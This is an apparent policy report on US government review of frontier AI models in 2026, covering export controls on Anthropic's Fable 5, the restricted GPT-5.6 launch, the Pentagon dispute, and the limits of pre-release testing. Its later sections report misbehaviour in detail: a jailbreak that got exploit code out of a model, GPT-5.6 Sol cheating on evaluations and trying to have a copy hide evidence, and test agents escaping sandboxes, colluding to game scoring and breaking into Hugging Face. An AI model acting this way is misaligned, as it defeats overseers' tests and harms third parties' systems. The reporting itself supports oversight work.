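The clearinghouse could therefore make a head start more useful even if it finds few flaws itself. But companies have to trust it with the flaws they find, as GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* pointed out. Moussouris recommended that the Treasury record the current state of repairs and publish its successes so people could judge whether the clearinghouse had helped.

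### American and British testers

In September 2026, the US and the UK, a close ally, disagreed over who should get access to new models first. Politico reported on 24 September that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official described this as "our policy with every new frontier model".

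A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic did not respond immediately. Anthropic had already withheld its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI and said the model was available only to a group of American organisations. This was a large change from June, when the company had opened Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries.

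UK AISI had still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that month. This is consistent with the official's description of the policy, since American agencies may have tested Astra first.

The British government played down the request and said the two countries were working closely. It added that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". The timing was awkward because Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York that week to promote UK AISI as a leader in international AI safety.

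The American reasoning is similar to the case for trusted partners. If a model can find flaws in US government systems, officials will want to fix those flaws before more people can use the model, including those in allied governments. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software and also need time to prepare. Two British government pilot projects used frontier models to find more than 1,000 possible flaws in official systems, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

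Testing in sequence also takes longer. If the Americans used their full 30 days and the British then needed 14, the two reviews would take 44 days, compared with 30 if they ran at the same time. A developer that did not want to wait could launch before the British tests finished. CAISI and UK AISI avoided this problem in 2024 by testing two models jointly.

The request lasted only a few weeks after it became public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, announced the next day that UK AISI would keep its early access. He said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest generation of models,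 but it is not publicly known whether it has since received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

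## How voluntary the arrangement is in practice

A developer can legally refuse a testing agreement, the 30-day window, or a request like the one about UK AISI. But the officials who make such requests work for an administration that also controls export licences and federal contracts. In June 2026 that administration held back Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 by legal order and OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 by request, within two weeks of each other.

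### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* summarises a report by The Information that officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them about the planned release.

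Three days after the launch, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, and his department declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

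The licence requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone but kept selling its older models. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software also lost access to the model. In Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for internal tools that automatically sent requests to the suspended models.

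Anthropic traced the letter to a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Echoes of Export Control Past* (Forecast International, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the problem. The administration may have tried persuasion first. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

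Anthropic disputed that the method was dangerous. It gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, even the older and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government has not published evidence that would allow a comparison.

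Officials may have had another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this with the company.

### How an is-informed letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, uses an is-informed letter to tell a single company confidentially that a specific export now needs a licence. Most export rules instead apply to everyone who handles a listed product. The requirement in the letter to Anthropic took effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new regulation. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

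Export law also applies to some transactions inside the United States. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law can treat this as an export to the employee's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and Lutnick relied on the idea in his letter to cover foreign users in the United States.

The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*:

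- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A regulation lets BIS require a licence when a product might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the case well. The regulation concerns a limited set of countries, but the letter covered citizens of every foreign country, including allies. Both grounds also require an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model over the internet probably does not count as one, because the user receives an answer and never sees the weights or the code. BIS took a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power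 over remote access, which suggests BIS did not already have it.

The government could reply that access to a model can be enough to copy part of it through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed-export rules exempt the machine-readable version of ordinary software, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer should not count as a controlled export just because it could be used for distillation.

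Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

No court is known to have ruled on the question. Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a court to undo. The department could try the same legal theory again.

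### What ended the suspension

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The letter also exempted those organisations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Bove, more than 100 companies and federal agencies gained or regained access to the model as a result.

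In the meantime, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which made the product slightly less useful. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own testers may not have thought the old safeguards justified a suspension.

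Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on releasing future ones, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026) reported.

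Anthropic's own list of commitments was longer. It promised the government broader early access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing capacity for government tests and research. Anthropic presented these commitments as an expansion of its existing cooperation, but it negotiated them while a legal order kept its best public model off the market. It is unclear whether the filter or the promises mattered more to Lutnick.

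Commerce Secretary Lutnick said on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The executive order's bar on mandatory licensing did not protect Anthropic, because Commerce had acted under export law.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI never received such a letter, as far as is known, but ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

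Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the request on 24 June. In a memo, he said that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" and that he hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later. According to The Decoder's summary, Lutnick also warned Altman in a call not to go ahead without approval from more agencies, although OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials.

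OpenAI began the preview for about 20 companies on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, and released the model to the public 13 days later, on 9 July. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched to everyone on 26 June, the request delayed the public release by the full 13 days, or 27 per cent of the typical seven-week lead. The delay caused by the request was probably shorter, since OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch anyway. It would be longer if talks with the government had already pushed back the preview. Fable's 18 days under export controls equal 37 per cent of a typical lead.

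| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government contact before launch | Tests of the safeguards | About a month of previews |
| First release | 9 June, to the public | 26 June, to about 20 companies |
| Form of the restriction | Licence requirement | Request from two White House offices |
| Legal basis | Export control law, disputed | None known |
| Duration | 18 days (12–30 June) | 13 days (26 June–9 July) |
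| Outcome | New filter and further commitments, then renewed sale | General release |

The timing also affected competition, because Anthropic could sell Fable 5 again from 1 July while OpenAI had to wait another eight days to offer its new model to everyone.

OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). No known law required the company to agree, but by refusing it would have risked receiving a letter as Anthropic had. By the time the preview began, Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks, and the official who had caused this had phoned Altman about GPT-5.6. Altman said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

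### Federal contracts and the supply-chain-risk designation

The government is also a large customer, and it can tell its contractors which products to avoid. Anthropic had a 200-million-dollar contract with the Pentagon, a little more than the company earned on an average day in the third quarter. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, even after the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then determined on 3 March that Anthropic's products were a significant supply chain risk. His department ordered their removal from its systems within 180 days and banned contractors from using them in military work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The ban could cost Anthropic more than the lost contract because it affects every customer that also sells to the military.

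The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. One law defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in a federal court in California, ruled that this definition did not cover a supplier enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her permanent injunction against the designation under that law was still in force in October, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

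The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the military version of Claude after delivery, but the court found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's open and honest enforcement of restrictions is not a supply chain risk under the law.

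Anthropic has challenged the appeals ruling, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a 13 November analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Unless the challenge succeeds, the second designation remains in force, and contractors that use Claude in federal work risk breaching their contracts. The government has not stopped using Anthropic's models altogether, since federal agencies were among the organisations Lutnick allowed to use Mythos 5 in June.

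The Pentagon penalised Anthropic because Claude refused too much, while Commerce penalised it because Fable 5 refused too little. A developer can partly reconcile these demands by selling versions with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable. But the appeals court's reasoning could apply to any American supplier whose restrictions interfere with government operations. Developers therefore have a reason to consult officials about what a model refuses as well as what it can do.

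Anthropic's plan to sell shares may also have put pressure on the company. Bove thought that open hostility with the administration or investors' fear of another shutdown could hinder the sale. The sale still went ahead in November and set a record.

### Is informal pressure less predictable than a rule?

Hoefer mainly objects that policy made case by case can become a rule before anyone has debated it. Each decision sets a precedent for the next, and affected companies don't get to comment as they would on a formal regulation. Anthropic had a related complaint. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear technical standards, which only Congress could pass.

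Both cases support the charge that the arrangement is unpredictable. Anthropic consulted the government, reportedly heard no objection, and lost its product three days after launch without a stated reason. OpenAI consulted senior officials and then learned from Lutnick that it needed more agencies to agree. Neither company could have looked up in advance which tests or approvals would be enough.

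Anthropic also argued that the apparent standard was unworkable. Every current model has some narrow jailbreak, so suspending models for one would stop nearly all launches. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
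- how little work it takes to turn it into an actual attack
- how easily someone else could find it

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same things. Officials might have scored it differently, but both sides would have had a specific question to settle before users lost access to a model. The companies' own scale may be too lenient, so the government would need to check it.

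A published rule would not remove all of the uncertainty if, like the executive order, it relied on a classified threshold.

Critics' second charge is that officials can use informal pressure to punish companies they dislike. This has stronger support in the Pentagon dispute than in the Fable case. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic, although the appeals court rejected the company's free speech claim over the other designation. No public evidence shows that Commerce had the same motive.

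The difference in treatment still looks suspicious because, by Anthropic's account, GPT-5.5 could do everything the jailbroken Fable 5 had done, and OpenAI kept selling it. The Decoder considered Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon a likely factor. But Fable's underlying model was much better at hacking than the safeguards on its public version allowed, so officials had reason to fear that a small gap in those safeguards would lead to a larger one. Two weeks later, they also restricted OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. Timing may partly explain why they used a harsher method on Anthropic. GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, so a request was enough, whereas Fable was already in use and Anthropic had reportedly declined to withdraw it.

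### Do the powers exist anyway?

Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that the government had its export and procurement powers before it set up any testing framework. Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the order on similar grounds. The Fable case partly supports them, since Lutnick used laws that predate the executive order. But the lawsuit disputed whether those laws cover access to a model.

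A company may gain little from being right about the law. The California ruling came almost six months after the Pentagon acted, more than three times as long as a typical lead on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic regained Fable 5 in 18 days by negotiating. When a product loses its value so quickly, the government can therefore use a legally doubtful power nearly as effectively as a clear one.

Some evidence supports the claim that cooperation makes formal orders rarer. OpenAI agreed to limit its launch and received no known order. Anthropic made its promises, and Lutnick withdrew the controls. Only one suspension of a commercial model under an is-informed letter is publicly known. But if companies comply because they fear a letter, the small number of letters doesn't show that they face little pressure. Officials also kept making requests, such as the one in September to withhold new models from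 UK AISI.

Speed is probably the best argument for keeping such a power. If testers discovered a dangerous jailbreak in a model with millions of users, a letter could take it offline the same evening, while a new regulation would take months. Hoefer also accepted that rulemaking often lags behind events when a technology moves this fast. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could keep this speed and reduce guesswork by publishing the technical criteria behind its concerns, using an existing category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know which models might need a licence.

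### Whether early testing protected the companies

For Anthropic, early testing did not prevent a suspension. The testers either missed Amazon's technique or did not consider it serious enough to delay the launch. Officials and Anthropic's engineers already knew how to work together, which may have shortened the suspension, but there is no way to check this. Even a good result from CAISI would not have bound Lutnick, although CAISI is part of his department. Without a known pass mark, a developer also has nothing official to cite when another official objects.

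OpenAI did somewhat better. It still needed approval for each customer after a month of previews, but officials raised their concerns before the launch, and a late launch is easier to manage than recalling a model that customers already depend on. The previews probably helped officials raise those concerns early, since they could hardly have asked for limits on a model they did not know about.

Both companies took part in early testing, so their experience cannot show what would happen to a company that refused. The nearest comparison is the Pentagon contract, where Anthropic refused a government demand. Anthropic was still fighting Hegseth's determination in court more than eight months after he made it.

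## What a test before release can miss

Even a developer that cooperates fully gives evaluators only a few weeks with one version of a model. Evaluators can show that the model is able to complete an attack, but a model that fails in their tests might succeed with different tools, different instructions or a larger computing budget. A short test therefore gives something close to a lower bound on what the model can do, and attackers have no time limit for finding out what else it can do.

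### Why short tests tend to underestimate a model

The number of tokens a model can use in a test can greatly affect its score. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI programming model, at first completed half of the tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When researchers gave it 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, that figure rose to 10.5 hours. Luck may explain part of the increase, because retrying only failed tasks can't lower a score. But Mythos Preview was also still improving near the token limit in UK AISI's tests.

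Better tools can have the same effect, as CAISI found in 2024 when it gave a model specialist biology software. New ways of using a model are harder to anticipate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared discoveries across tests they should have worked on separately, and OpenAI concluded that the agents could do far more together than any one could alone. An evaluator who tests one agent at a time would miss what the agents can do together.

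A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and observed that the model often reasoned about its test environment. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since OpenAI would probably also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that behaved much better, because training might only have taught that model to avoid detection. METR wrote that an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation cannot settle whether this has happened, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

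Some tests overstate what a model can do, as with UK AISI's tests on undefended networks. A model can also cheat to get a score it could not have earned honestly.

### One model with three scores

METR's usual measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about ten hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the hours refer to human working time, not how long the model runs.

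METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one software task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
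| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest figure, 270 hours, equals nearly seven weeks of full-time human work and is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. The lowest puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

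Suppose a law required a government review of every model with a horizon of 24 hours or more. Sol would need a review under either of the other two methods, but not under METR's standard one. The choice of method would change the result for any threshold between 11.3 and 270 hours, so whoever writes the scoring rule largely decides which models the law covers. Even under the standard method, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the evidence does not show clearly whether Sol meets the 24-hour threshold. A threshold below five hours would clearly have covered Sol, but also many less capable models.

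Officials could instead review any model whose interval reaches the threshold. Sol would then need a review, since the upper end of its interval is 40 hours. This rule would miss fewer dangerous models but delay more harmless ones. It would also give developers a reason to help make the measurement more precise.

Cheating is even harder to score in a hacking test. If an agent gets the answer by breaking into the software that runs the test, marking the attempt as a failure would give a low score to a model that has shown considerable hacking skill. Marking it as a success could overstate the model's ability at the original task. Developers do not know how such cases count toward the NSA's classified threshold.

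METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also reviewed the text before publication, although METR said this did not change its conclusions. The judgement seems reasonable, but a binding threshold would need firmer evidence than a trend and the developer's own figures.

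### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a test caused harm while it was still running. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and these models had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. Agents escaped from their isolated environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

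Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they joined to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring software did not include the check they were trying to get around.

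The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including login details for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data. The outside investigators looked only at the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, so they did not check OpenAI's account of the damage or judge its safeguards.

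OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security investigation. It repaired the affected system and then resumed the tests.
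- On 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on 20 July.

OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved them with hindsight, so the version it had in July might have done worse.

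### What a review tied to release could have changed

A pre-release review would probably have done nothing about the main model in the incident, because OpenAI had no launch planned for it. The executive order lets a developer consult officials early, but a company has little reason to do so for a model it does not plan to share.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test of the idea because it had already gone through a kind of review. OpenAI had shown the model to officials for a month, limited its first customers at the officials' request and let METR evaluate it. OpenAI then made Sol generally available on 9 July, two days before the break-in. A longer delay would have kept Sol from customers, but OpenAI could still have used it in the same internal tests.

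The review produced one useful warning. METR reported on 26 June that Sol cheated unusually often and sometimes concealed misbehaviour. Two weeks later, an attempt to cheat on a test led to the break-in. OpenAI could have used METR's finding to tighten its own tests, but METR had no power to make it do so. METR had also counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use as a good sign, but that monitoring did not cover the tests in which the break-in began.

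More testing before release can add to the danger, as UK AISI's incident that month showed. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-deployment tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that developers can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments.

Rules for the earlier stages would address this risk more directly. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at Sol's level or above uses software tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containment to the FRONTIER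 Act, an AI law proposed in Congress. Such rules would apply even to models that developers never planned to sell.

Finding out why an incident happened also takes more access than a pre-release tester usually gets. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. This access would help them determine whether training had rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI found evidence that it had. In one training run, agents increasingly probed their environment for weaknesses, and some received rewards for solutions they obtained that way.

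### Risks outside the cyber threshold

The order's threshold covers only hacking ability, so it leaves out biological weapons and whether a model stays within its instructions. In the Hugging Face incident, staying within instructions mattered as much as hacking skill. The break-in happened only because the model was skilled enough to carry it out and did not stop when it met an impossible task.

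Behaviour is also harder to certify than capability because it depends on the software and instructions around a model. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. An evaluator who tested only that setup might have found that the model behaved well and missed the danger in OpenAI's own laboratory. Business customers often build their own software around a model, so a good result for ChatGPT may not apply to their products either.

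A model's abilities can also change soon after a test. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June and its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's claim that both use the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model's skills and behaviour. An assessment of GLM-5.2 on its release day would have been out of date 59 days later, even though the developer had not trained a new model from scratch. New tools can also raise a model's abilities without further training.

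### How far behind open-weight models are

The White House framework does not cover open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese. An American review can keep a dangerous ability out of attackers' hands for no longer than it takes these models to catch up with the best closed ones.

The average lag of four months that Epoch AI measured in May 2026 equals 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the lag had narrowed. It may have been slightly smaller than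 measured, because the testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

CAISI's own assessment reached a similar result. It put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on hacking, but closer to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on overall ability. A general index can therefore make an open model look further behind on hacking than it is.

Newer estimates differ on whether the gap is still closing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability in October and found a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.3. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured general ability and found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

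| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months for the closest model |

The gap between models can depend on how hard the test is. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reported in November that the testing company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved users completed about 81 per cent of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, could not complete the hardest exploits in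 the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. Open models seem to catch up on routine attacks before they catch up on the hardest ones.

### What a few months can buy

Suppose an American developer finishes a model on 1 March, and an open-weight model with the same hacking ability will appear on 1 August. Defenders have 153 days to prepare. If the developer delays its public launch by 30 days, attackers wait longer for the American model, but the open-weight model still arrives on 1 August. The delay helps defenders only if they have the American model in the meantime. If the government alone has it for the first 30 days, as the order allows, banks and software companies get it on 31 March and lose about a fifth of their preparation time.

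Delaying the American model's release could also delay the open model if its developers rely on distillation, because they could not start until they had access to the American model. But it is uncertain how much Chinese progress depends on distillation, so counting on the extra time would be risky.

The safeguards on the open models that UK AISI tested barely hindered the testers. The models were also cheap to run. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek did not get as far.

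Four months is still useful time for repairs. If patching a serious flaw took two weeks, Glasswing's average, about 15 weeks would remain to install the fix. Large companies can often install it in that time, but Hacktron's *php2shell* points out that some systems stay unpatched for months or years because their owners lack staff or cannot tolerate the downtime.

Hacktron, a security company, also tested whether the gap between models matters after a flaw becomes public. It gave five models a working attack on the php2shell flaw and asked them to adapt it to a different, isolated server. The two closed models succeeded within hours, and the three open ones failed. This was one task, set by a company with a commercial interest in security, but the result is consistent with events outside the test. Attackers tried to exploit the flaw in October, and by the end of the month Hacktron had found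 no convincing public evidence of large-scale success.

A published fix can also help attackers for a while, because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can reduce this danger by shipping fixes faster, but a longer wait before an American model's launch would not speed up their fixes.

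The people who fix security flaws are also under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described a wave of serious flaws that researchers disclosed in October and cited a report that emergency cybersecurity teams were struggling to keep up. He saw this as a sign that the system was working, because more people were finding and fixing flaws. If those teams are already at their limit, though, adding staff will help more than giving them extra months to make repairs.

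Open models can help with this work, and defenders can use them without first being selected as trusted partners. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, called this overstated because hospitals, unlike criminal groups, cannot change their tactics in a week.

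## Secrecy and independence of the reviewing agencies

The US administration keeps nearly everything about its reviews of advanced models secret, so outsiders cannot check them the way they can check METR's evaluations. Because METR published its method, outsiders know that its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how the evaluators counted cheating. With the government's reviews, outsiders also have to trust the agencies involved, one of which has lost two directors since April 2026.

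### What is secret and why

Executive Order 14409 classifies only the benchmarking process, but the administration has also withheld the threshold, the names of any covered models, and the framework it completed in August.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticised the order but accepted that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, and its score would then be a poor measure of its real hacking skill.

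Whether to keep the threshold secret is harder to decide. A developer that knew the exact level could adjust a model to fall just below it. But a general description would help attackers little, since UK AISI already publishes how often named models complete its simulated attacks. Keeping designations secret makes most sense before launch, when thieves could learn from them which unreleased model is worth stealing. Secrecy matters much less after launch, and OpenAI itself announced that Astra had reached its Critical level.

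| Information | Could an attacker use it? |
|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Yes |
| Flaws that a review has found | Yes, until someone repairs them |
| Names of trusted partners | Yes, to find an unreleased model |
| Which models are covered | Before launch, but hardly afterwards |
| General description of the threshold | Very little |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Very little |
| Deadlines for officials' decisions | No |
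| How a developer can appeal | No |
| Legal basis of the framework | No |

Developers and prospective partners need the last four items most for planning. Nobody outside the process knows whether the framework contains deadlines or a way to appeal.

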